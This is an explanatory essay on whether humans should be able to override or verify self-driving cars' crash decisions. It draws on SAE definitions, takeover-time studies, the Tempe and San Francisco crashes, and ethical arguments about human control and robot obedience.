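# Human override of crash decisions in self-driving cars, and the risk of a command to harm

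## What does it mean for a human to override or verify a crash decision?

Software in a self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate in traffic without a person working the controls. Cameras, radar and other sensors send data to the software, which tracks the road users around the car and plans a path among them. In 2020 the American company Waymo became the first to offer taxi rides with nobody at the wheel, and driverless taxis now run in a number of cities. They still crash occasionally, and when a collision is imminent the software has to choose how to brake and steer.

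Engineers, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether a human should be able to overrule a self-driving car's crash decision, or should have to approve it before the car acts. Part of the disagreement comes from the term "human control", which can mean a passenger's stop button, a technician's mouse click in a distant office or a driver grabbing the wheel. These affect the car in quite different ways.

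### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts automation into six levels by the roles that the human and the system play, not by how well the system drives.

| Level | Who controls the car and watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot go on | What happens when the person asks for control |
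|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does both | The human | The human already has it |
| 1 and 2 | The system steers or controls speed (Level 1) or does both (Level 2); the human watches the road | The human | The system lets go at once |
| 3 | The system, within set conditions | A human in reserve, after a request from the system | The system lets go at once |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop | The system may delay the handover, or the design may rule it out |
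| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | As at Level 4 |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the software may keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead for an hour at a time, but the human is still the driver and must notice whatever appears on the road. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on) drives the car, and SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of that system's work. At Level 4 a person in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system is on.

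Having one of these roles doesn't guarantee that a person can perform it. SAE International still classes a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep as the person in reserve, so a car designed for human override may have nobody fit to use it. At the upper levels, what the occupant can do also varies by model. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same terms, distinguishes trips on which driving is optional from those on which you are not allowed to drive.

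Driving also has layers, and a command can apply to any of them. Following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon, SAE International distinguishes strategic (route), tactical (manoeuvre) and operational (vehicle control) effort. The route layer covers whether to go, when, where and by which roads. The manoeuvre layer includes choosing a speed and deciding to overtake. Vehicle control consists of the split-second corrections to steering, brakes and accelerator that keep a car in its lane or away from a sudden obstacle. An automated driving system performs the manoeuvre and vehicle-control layers, while the user or the company that dispatches the car normally handles the route.

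### What a crash decision is

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives this account in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which also records Waymo's report that her injuries were minor. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car had braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before it hit her.

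That hard braking was a crash decision, meaning the system's choice of how to brake and steer when a collision is likely or unavoidable, and of what to do just after one. All three layers of driving led up to the impact. The route took the car past a school, the manoeuvre layer had it travelling at about 17 mph among double-parked vehicles, and vehicle control applied the brakes. When NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, it asked whether the car had shown appropriate caution given the school and the time of day, and how it had behaved after the impact. A person might have corrected the car by sending it down another street or slowing it before the child appeared, but neither command would have overridden the crash decision itself.

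Nothing in the public account suggests that the car had to trade one person's injury against another's. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, discussed cases in which a car would have to. He argued that better sensors will not eliminate such cases. A car waiting at a red light, boxed in on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind, cannot avoid a collision. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Goodall also described a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course. The bus has drifted so far that a correction is unlikely, and without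 one the crash is severe.

To compare the three paths the software needs some measure of how bad each one is. Goodall gave a primitive version:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a path, x is one of its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of that outcome and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes the path. For each path, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the path with the lowest sum. In an invented example, leaving the bridge has severity 8 and the head-on crash has severity 5, both certain, while squeezing past has a 90% chance of a crash of severity 7 and otherwise no crash. The sums are 8, 5 and 6.3, so the car hits the bus head-on. If the severity of the crash from squeezing past were 5.5 instead of 7, that path's sum would be 4.95 and the car would try to squeeze past, even though nothing else had changed.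 Goodall regarded the probabilities as the technically hard part and the severities as the morally hard part.

He also noted that a human driver decides how to crash in the moment, often badly, whereas a programmer set the car's logic months or years earlier. Fortune (2015) linked the same worry to the lack of an override, saying that the manufacturer has to resolve the dilemma when the people on board cannot overrule the controls quickly or reliably, or at all. Iyad Rahwan and his colleagues, who built the Moral Machine to survey public opinion on such choices, wrote in a passage quoted by the British magazine Prospect that humanity has never before let a machine decide who should live "in a fraction of a second, without real-time supervision".

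### Forms of human control

An override is a human input that replaces the action the system has chosen. Verification is a human check that approves or rejects an action before the system carries it out. If the human does nothing, a car with an override goes ahead, while a car that needs verification waits. In Santa Monica, an override would have meant somebody pressing a pedal or turning the wheel while the car was already braking. With verification, the car would have waited for somebody's approval before braking, while covering about 7.6 metres every second at 17 mph. Experiments are needed to establish how quickly people can do either.

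"Override" can also refer to software overriding a human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) uses stories about a man named Hank. In some, Hank drives and the car's software can override him; in others, the software drives and Hank can override it. Only the second arrangement is a human override. Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, is similar to the first but more limited. The stories also distinguish two mistakes Hank can make. He can fail to step in when the car is about to kill five men, or he can step in when he should have left the car alone.

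The ethics setting is the earliest form of human control. Before the journey, a person chooses a preference for how to distribute harm in a crash, such as protecting the occupants over people outside. In Goodall's formula, this changes the severities, and the software still calculates the sum. The setting neither overrides nor verifies a crash decision, because no decision exists yet when the person chooses it.

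During the trip, a person may have to approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. In German law, a technical supervisor is the natural person who can deactivate a driverless car or release a manoeuvre for it. Rödl & Partner, a German advisory firm, published a proposal for driverless transport in which this supervisor would sit in a control centre, able to release a manoeuvre, specify one or switch the car off. The car would plan and carry out all the steering and obtain only an authorisation for its plan. Releasing a manoeuvre is pure verification. It suits a car that is stopped behind a broken-down lorry and proposes to drive round it, because waiting a little longer does no great harm. Specifying a manoeuvre is an override at the manoeuvre layer, because the supervisor's plan can then replace the car's.

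SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere when a driverless car meets a situation it cannot manage. It gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks. An assistant verifies the car's plan by confirming it and overrides the plan by changing it, such as from "stop" to "proceed". In both cases the assistant has no steering or braking controls, so the automated driving system still does all the steering and braking, including any emergency braking on the new path.

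An order to stop overrides the car's choice to keep going and leaves the rest to the software. SAE International suggests that passengers in cars without driving controls might pull an emergency lever. The system would then either halt the car in its path or seek a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop in a safe place, for a car that cannot continue. A committee text of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, allows either the car or its technical supervisor to initiate the same stop. Some parking systems move the car only while the driver, standing outside, holds down a button on the key. If a dog wanders into the way, the driver lets go and the car stops. Holding the button amounts to continuous verification, which works because a car at parking speed can stop safely at almost any moment.

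Full takeover gives the human the most control and comes latest, often when the danger is already in view. Someone in the driver's seat uses the wheel and pedals, or a remote driver controls the car over a wireless link. SAE International gives the remote driver express authority to overrule the system's steering, braking and acceleration, which distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance even when the same company employs both kinds of worker. A takeover that the human starts is a full override, but one requested by a Level 3 system is less than that, because the system is handing over the task and has no competing plan for the human to overrule.

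Designers can make a car delay a human takeover. A Level 4 car in a tight curve may release the controls only gradually, as the person's steering shows she is ready, and a car in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy before handing over control. SAE International goes further and accepts that designers may deliberately let the software overrule the occupant, shutting her out altogether to reduce the risk of a crash.

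### Who might give the command

The human who overrides or verifies a crash decision is most obviously the occupant, though in a robotaxi she may have only a stop lever. It could also be the owner, who need not be in the car. A Level 5 car could drive empty to an airport to fetch the owner's family, and if it had an ethics setting, the choice would be the owner's as much as the passengers'. A fleet's owner is a company, whose remote workers may advise the car, drive it or dispatch it, and one worker may do more than one of these jobs.

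SAE International does not consider a police officer a remote driver for announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign, because the officer has only created a condition that the system senses and must still interpret. The same holds for a motorist who flashes his headlamps to invite overtaking. This reasoning would not apply to an electronic order that made the car pull over, because the system would have nothing to interpret.

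The manufacturer gives its commands in advance and to many cars at once. It wrote or trained the software and can update it, which changes every car that runs the new version. NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles used the system involved in Santa Monica. The last possible commander is an intruder, who has no right to give orders but can give them by getting into a channel that someone else uses legitimately.

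This creates a problem for anyone who designs such a channel. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by ASU College of Law, says it is impossible to build in a way for the police to order a self-driving car to pull over that a carjacker could not also use. The problem exists even if that claim is too strong, because an intruder may one day get through, or an authorized user may mean harm. The remote assistant's instruction to drive over an empty bag is useful when the object is an empty bag. If the object is a person lying in the road and the assistant knows it, the same instruction is a harmful command, meaning one given to make the car injure somebody it would otherwise avoid. The car cannot tell the two apart from the wording alone.

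Limiting how much control people have over the car reduces both their ability to correct its errors and their ability to make it cause harm. A stop lever can correct few errors, but it also gives a malicious passenger few ways to hurt anyone. A remote link to the steering can correct nearly any error, but someone could also use it to aim the car at a person. Removing human control entirely would prevent anyone from ordering the car to hit a pedestrian, but it would also prevent anyone from stopping the car when its software mistakes a pedestrian for an empty bag.

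## Is there time for a human to check a crash decision?

A person can correct a car's mistake only if the correction reaches the brakes or the steering before the collision. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², it stops in 1.7 seconds and about 12 metres. Any delay before the brakes come on adds to that distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the braking. If the software had to wait 1.5 seconds for a human to approve the braking, the car would travel another 21 metres before braking and need 33 metres in all to stop. If the human sat in a control centre and the wireless link took 0.3 seconds to carry the video there and the command back, that would add about 4 metres. The 0.3 seconds is an assumption, since links vary, but every extra tenth of a second adds 1.4 metres.

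The two terms in the formula, the distance travelled while waiting and the braking distance, are equal when t = v/(2a), which is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h. If an obstacle appears exactly one braking distance ahead and approval takes that long or longer, the car hits it at full speed. At 100 km/h the limit doubles to 1.7 seconds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled while waiting grows only in proportion to it.

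A car with an override brakes without waiting for the human. After 1.5 seconds of braking from 50 km/h, it has slowed to about 7 km/h and will stop in some 20 centimetres, so an override could change almost nothing. After the same time braking from 100 km/h, it would still be doing 57 km/h with about 16 metres to go, and a swerve could change what it hit, for better or worse. At city speeds, an override therefore matters mainly when the software has failed to brake.

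### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence on whether 1.5 seconds is a fair allowance for the human. It pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the participant sits with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, often reading or watching a film, until the car asks for help or a hazard appears. The researchers measure the takeover time from that moment to the participant's first braking, steering or button press.

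In the experiments, average takeover times for 520 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of these averages was 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers. In the most urgent conditions, where a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants were told to react as fast as possible, the mean fell to 2.25 seconds. A car doing 50 km/h covers 31 metres in that time. Even at the fastest average, 0.69 seconds, a car that waited for the human would have only about 2.5 metres left to brake and would hit the obstacle at roughly 45 km/h.

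Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of changing one condition at a time. The baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, after an audible request, by someone looking at a screen they did not have to hold.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.15 s |
| The person is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The person must take other traffic into account | 2.58 s |
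| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The car has Level 2 automation, so the person should be watching the road | 1.62 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

The last row shows that takeover time is partly a matter of choice. People who have longer tend to check their mirrors and settle into the seat before they touch the controls. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the same pattern, with longer time budgets generally leading to slower takeovers and better driving afterwards. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds is therefore not a biological limit, and simulators may slow people further because nobody in them is in real danger.

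Other features of the experiments make people look faster than they would be on the road. Participants took over about a second sooner the second time than the first, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a car owner might meet one such emergency in ten years. The reported averages left out participants who never reacted. Timing stopped at the first input, which in several studies meant pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down or turning the wheel by two degrees. Some of the quickest responses were dangerous because the participant braked or steered violently.

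More important for crash decisions, these experiments measure how quickly people react. A person checking a crash decision would also have to understand what the car proposed, see the alternatives and compare the likely injuries, which must take longer than braking.

### Was Goodall right?

Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argued that a car must decide by itself how to distribute risk, because human drivers will not be able to oversee such decisions. Most of the takeover experiments did not yet exist, so he used a figure from road design. American guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h. Car radar at the time could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead.

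People in the later experiments usually touched the controls much sooner than that, but the two figures measure different things. The road-design distances allow for complicated manoeuvres, such as changing lanes on the way to a toll booth, and Goodall described them as the upper end of what drivers need. His conclusion still holds with the better data when a collision is a second or two away, since even 1.62 seconds is nearly twice the 0.87 seconds available at 50 km/h. But he applied it to every decision that shifts risk from one person to another, including decisions in simple manoeuvres, some of which leave plenty of time.

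Goodall pointed out why it is hard to give the human more time by warning them earlier. In a study of ordinary driving, some motorists drove fast towards a stationary queue and moved into an empty turning lane at the last moment. In the sensor data this safe manoeuvre often looked just like a near-crash, so the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. A car that warned its occupant every time would give so many false alarms that the occupant would learn to ignore them, but waiting until the danger was clear would use up the seconds the human needs.

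### Tempe, 2018

Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off and chose to wait. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

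Uber had limited its software to braking at 7 m/s², although the car could brake harder. When the software calculated that avoiding a collision would require braking harder than that, or very abruptly, it held back all emergency braking for one second. During that second it rechecked the hazard, and the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause to stop the car making extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

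| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will continue along the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a bend and Herzberg comes into normal view |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and starts the one-second pause | Still looking down |
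| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had travelled about 19 metres during the one-second pause. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause, and the brakes had worked at full force immediately, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. This rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an idea of how much faster a car can hit someone if it waits one second for a human.

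The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. To stop short of her, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving the bend. That is a short time by the standards of the takeover experiments, but a slightly later response might also have saved her. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, and in 17 of 20 variations the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real success rate might have been lower.

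An attentive operator would have had time to override the software in Tempe. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing factors. It also treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Research on aircraft, ships and industrial plants shows that people are poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. The human check therefore becomes less dependable as the software improves and fails less often.

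Uber later removed the pause, let the software brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also put a second person back in the car. The operators were still responsible for intervening, but the car no longer delayed its own braking to give them time to do so.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started driving again with her underneath.

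The most detailed technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, whose analysis was part of a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. That is a reason to be cautious about the review's conclusions on Cruise's conduct, but there is less reason to doubt the technical errors it describes, because they reflect badly on Cruise.

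According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the accident. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. She had dropped out of view of its lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects. The software then classified the impact as a side collision, as Fortune (2024) also reported, and started pulling the car over to get it out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet and caused severe injuries.

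The car had made two crash decisions, first to brake and then to pull over. Nobody could have checked the first, because the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. The car decided to pull over after it had stopped, when waiting for a human check would have done much less harm. Exponent, quoted by Reuters, said an alert human driver would have known that there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

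Cruise's remote staff appear to have had very little time to stop the pullover. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw, though it reconstructed almost everything else. Fox Business gives the car's speed during the pullover as 7.7 mph. A car would cover the 20 feet of dragging in 1.8 seconds at a steady 7.7 mph, or in about 3.5 seconds if it accelerated evenly from rest to that speed. Suppose a remote worker was already watching, had a stop command available and needed 2.25 seconds to react, and the link added a delay of 0.3 seconds. The command would have spared the woman about half of the dragging if the car took 3.5 seconds, but would have arrived after the car had finished moving if it took 1.8.

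The car began to pull over almost at once, before the remote team had time to assess the scene, so an override was close to useless. If the car had asked the team to verify the pullover first, they would not have needed to react quickly, because the car would have stayed still until they answered.

Waymo's collision with the child in Santa Monica shows the slower procedure. The NTSB reports that the car came to rest in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb. By then the child had walked there herself. The agent was more than a thousand miles away, but a link delay of a few tenths of a second made no difference because the car had already stopped.

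Standing still can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that blocks a narrow street may delay an ambulance. A rule that the car must wait for approval therefore has to state how long it waits and what it does if nobody answers. The person approving also needs to see enough of the scene. A Cruise employee looking only at the lidar data would not have seen the woman, because the sensor had not detected her.

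### Which decisions can wait

A blocked road gives a human the most time. A remote assistant can take a minute to approve a path around a broken-down lorry, but the approval covers only the path. At 10 km/h, the car can stop within half a metre once it brakes, but it would travel more than 6 metres before a remote worker who took 2.25 seconds to react could brake. If a child steps out from behind the lorry, the software has to brake without waiting for a human.

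| Decision | Time available | Useful human check |
|---|---|---|
| Braking or swerving to avoid a sudden obstacle at 50 km/h | Less than a second | None during the event; people must review the software's policy beforehand |
| Reacting to a visible hazard that the software has misjudged | 2 to 4 seconds in Tempe | Override by a driver who is already watching the road |
| Moving off after a crash | Seconds to minutes, depending on traffic and injuries | Verification, with the car staying put unless traffic makes that dangerous |
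| Passing a blocked road | Usually minutes | Verification or a new path, with emergency braking left to the car |

People can still check the policy behind a split-second decision, meaning the rules and trained behaviour that determine what the car will do in a given kind of situation. They can do this months before the event and take as long as they need. For example, a reviewer could have read Uber's rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable and asked why the car should not brake hard anyway to reduce the speed of the impact. After the Tempe crash, Uber reran the scenario with newer software. In the simulation, the car classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

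Reading the rules would not have exposed everything that went wrong in Tempe. Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change erased the movement history it needed to predict her path. In San Francisco, pulling over after a minor side collision may well have been a sensible rule, but the car followed it while a woman lay underneath. Reviewers therefore need to test how the car behaves when it misperceives its surroundings, as well as when it perceives them correctly.

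Cruise changed its policy only after the injury. According to NHTSA, the company filed a recall in November 2023 because its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. The affected versions had been running on 950 vehicles. Because these vehicles all had the same fault in their policy, one review before release could have caught it in all of them.

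## Why give a human the last word, and why not?

Some decisions, such as whether to move off after a crash, leave enough time for a human to check them, but that doesn't mean the human should prevail when she disagrees with the car. People who favour human authority appeal to moral judgement and personal freedom. Their opponents point to the people outside the car, who may be hurt if the human gets it wrong.

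### The responsible driver

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed fourteen experts, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical guidelines for automated cars. The report of this Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains twenty rules, and defences of human control usually start with rules 6 and 8.

Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one person's life and another's. The Commission held that these decisions depend on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Software therefore cannot "replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver". Part of the argument comes from German criminal law. A driver who kills one person to save several acts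 unlawfully, but a court that reviews the circumstances afterwards may find that he was not culpable. A programmer has to decide before the circumstances are known, and would in effect turn the court's occasional leniency into a general instruction.

The Commission illustrated the problem with a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or carry on and risk killing them. In an automated car, a programmer has already made that choice, and even if it is correct, the programmer has made a decision about another person's death. The Commission described people subject to such decisions as heteronomous, meaning governed by someone else's will, and also feared that the state would prescribe the correct choice.

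Rule 8 supports a human override less than it seems to. The Commission concluded from the rule that an independent public agency should study crashes and the lessons from them, and did not ask for an override in dilemmas. Elsewhere in the report, it accepted that if there is no time to hand over control in an emergency, the car should keep it while coming to a safe stop.

Rule 8 also compares software with an idealised driver, who weighs the situation responsibly. In a real emergency, a driver may have only a second or two. According to Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver*, many people instinctively want to override the computer when an accident is imminent, which is when humans do worst. A startled driver who jerks the wheel towards the cliff has hardly exercised the moral capacity that the Commission wanted to protect. Programmers and regulators have far more time for moral reasoning,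 but they have to decide without knowing the particulars of the emergency.

### Freedom to overrule the car

The Ethics Commission said in rule 6 that society may have an ethical duty to introduce automated driving where it would prevent harm. But it considered a law requiring people to use fully automated cars questionable, and did not think a general gain in safety could justify one by itself. In its view, personal autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit. "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," it wrote. It was also concerned that people who stop driving lose the skill and can't take back control even if they want to.

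This argument supports letting people choose whether to use automation more than it supports letting them overrule a crash decision. Someone who exceeds an advisory limit on an empty road mostly endangers himself, whereas overriding a swerve may send the car towards a cyclist who had no say in the decision. The Commission itself wanted the law to balance personal freedom against the freedom and safety of others.

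In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) derived the override from the right to self-determination, but made it depend on the level of automation. Up to Level 3, the driver should be able to override at any time. At Level 4, the driver should be able to override only when this does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, and they suggested a time lag as one way to ensure this. An immediate intervention could disrupt a plan that the car has partly carried out and increase the risk to everybody nearby. At Level 5 they saw no need for an override, because the occupants may be children, people without a licence or people who are badly out of practice. If the driver is drunk or otherwise impaired, the car should limit the override and ask for confirmation first.

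A time lag or a request for confirmation would make the override almost useless in a crash. At city speeds, even a one-second lag on top of the person's reaction time would usually make the command too late. These guidelines therefore preserve the occupant's authority over the journey but largely withdraw it in an emergency. Lütge and colleagues proposed that an organisation in each jurisdiction review fatal crashes afterwards, with permission to examine the car's code and data.

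### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of lethal force and responsible for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the phrase into two conditions and began to apply them to self-driving cars. They started from the observation that a person can take part in a process without controlling it in any morally important sense, for example by pushing a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

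They called one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. They gave the example of an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco fails the same test. The woman underneath it was the reason to stay put, but the car would have pulled over whether she was there or not.

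A car can satisfy the tracking condition without following the wishes of whoever sits in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that a self-driving car should respond to all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not to an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Engineers can also satisfy the condition by changing the road. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane.

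The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. In one of their military examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. Something similar could happen with a self-driving car if the engineers know what its sensors miss but a passenger with an override button believes the sensors miss nothing.

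On this account, an override is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control of a car. Airline pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. Much of a pilot's responsibility is to check beforehand that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. Likewise, an engineer who reviewed a car's crash policy months ahead, knew its limits and accepted responsibility for it could meet the tracing condition even if the car had no steering wheel.

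Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledged that, under their account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. They imagined a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. This case meets their two conditions because the weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces back to her. A car that ran down a pedestrian on its owner's orders could meet them in the same way. Excluding that result requires deciding whose reasons count, which the definition leaves open.

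### What if the machine drives better?

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argued that it will eventually be wrong for humans to control cars. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others without their consent. The public tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because people need transport, but supports laws against drunk driving because the extra danger is unnecessary. Once cars can drive themselves with less risk to third parties than a human driver poses, anyone who takes the wheel will also be adding unnecessary danger. Human drivers will then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", and the law should stop them from driving. Sparrow and Howard also thought it unethical to sell driverless cars before that point.

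They rejected human supervision as a compromise, because an ordinary person in a reliable car soon stops watching the road and gets out of practice. They thought a remote operator would be no better and possibly worse, since someone responsible for many cars would know even less about the situation than a person inside. They also expected injured people to sue manufacturers for offering manual control, arguing that it made the car an unsafe product.

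Sparrow and Howard conceded that "safer than a human" is ambiguous. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still less safe than most drivers. A utilitarian would introduce such a car because it lowers the number of deaths. A follower of Kant, who refuses to trade one person's safety for another's, might wait until the car outperformed the best human driver. Sparrow and Howard expected engineers to move quickly from the first standard to the second. They doubted that any government could ban manual driving outright, and thought governments more likely to require that new cars have no manual controls, or to forbid people to drive a car that can drive itself.

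The best reply to Sparrow and Howard is that they compared human drivers with self-driving cars, whereas an override combines the two. The machine drives nearly all the time and the human occasionally steps in, which can be safer than the machine alone if people step in mostly when the machine is wrong. A fleet with an excellent average record may still contain a car that is about to drag somebody along the road, and a person who stops it reduces the danger to a third party. The principle that forbids driving for pleasure would then favour the override. Sparrow and Howard had good reasons to doubt that a bored supervisor would react in time, but those reasons have less force when the car has already stopped and is waiting for an instruction.

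Their view conflicts with the Ethics Commission's rule 6, because they would accept a gain in safety as a justification for compulsory automation. They and the Commission disagree much less about crash decisions, since the Commission also leaves the car in control when there is no time to hand over to the driver.

### Is a duty to intervene fair?

If a person has the last word, the law may also require her to use it. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) considered a duty to watch the road and intervene when necessary to avoid an accident. In their view, this duty is legitimate only if the user has a real chance to intervene, because blaming someone for causing a death by inattention amounts to defamation if he never had a real chance to prevent it. They also discussed an alternative in which the user has no duty to intervene, and perhaps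 no means of doing so, but is still financially, though not criminally, responsible for accidents.

By this standard, a general duty to intervene would be unfair in many crashes. An attentive operator in Tempe would have had a brief chance to intervene, but nobody could have stopped the Cruise taxi from hitting the woman in San Francisco.

A defender of the duty could answer that a person can give up her chance to prevent a crash before the danger arises, as a drunk driver does, and still be to blame. That seems right for the Tempe operator, whose job was to watch the road, but less convincing for an ordinary owner who has got used to a reliable car. The fairness objection also applies only to the duty. A manufacturer could give passengers a stop button they are free to ignore, and nobody would be unfairly blamed for not using it.

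### When obeying an order does worse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines mathematically when a robot does better by following a person's order literally and when it does better by working out what the person wants. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should defer to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

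In their model, a human gives an order and the robot then chooses an action, which may be a different one. The value of an action a is

R(a) = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the features of the action, which for a car might include its speed and smoothness, and θ contains the weight the human gives each feature. The human knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. She makes mistakes, and the probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β), where β measures how error-prone she is. When choosing between two actions that differ in value by 2, a person with β = 0.5 orders the better one about 98% of the time, and a person with β = 2 does so about 73% of the time.

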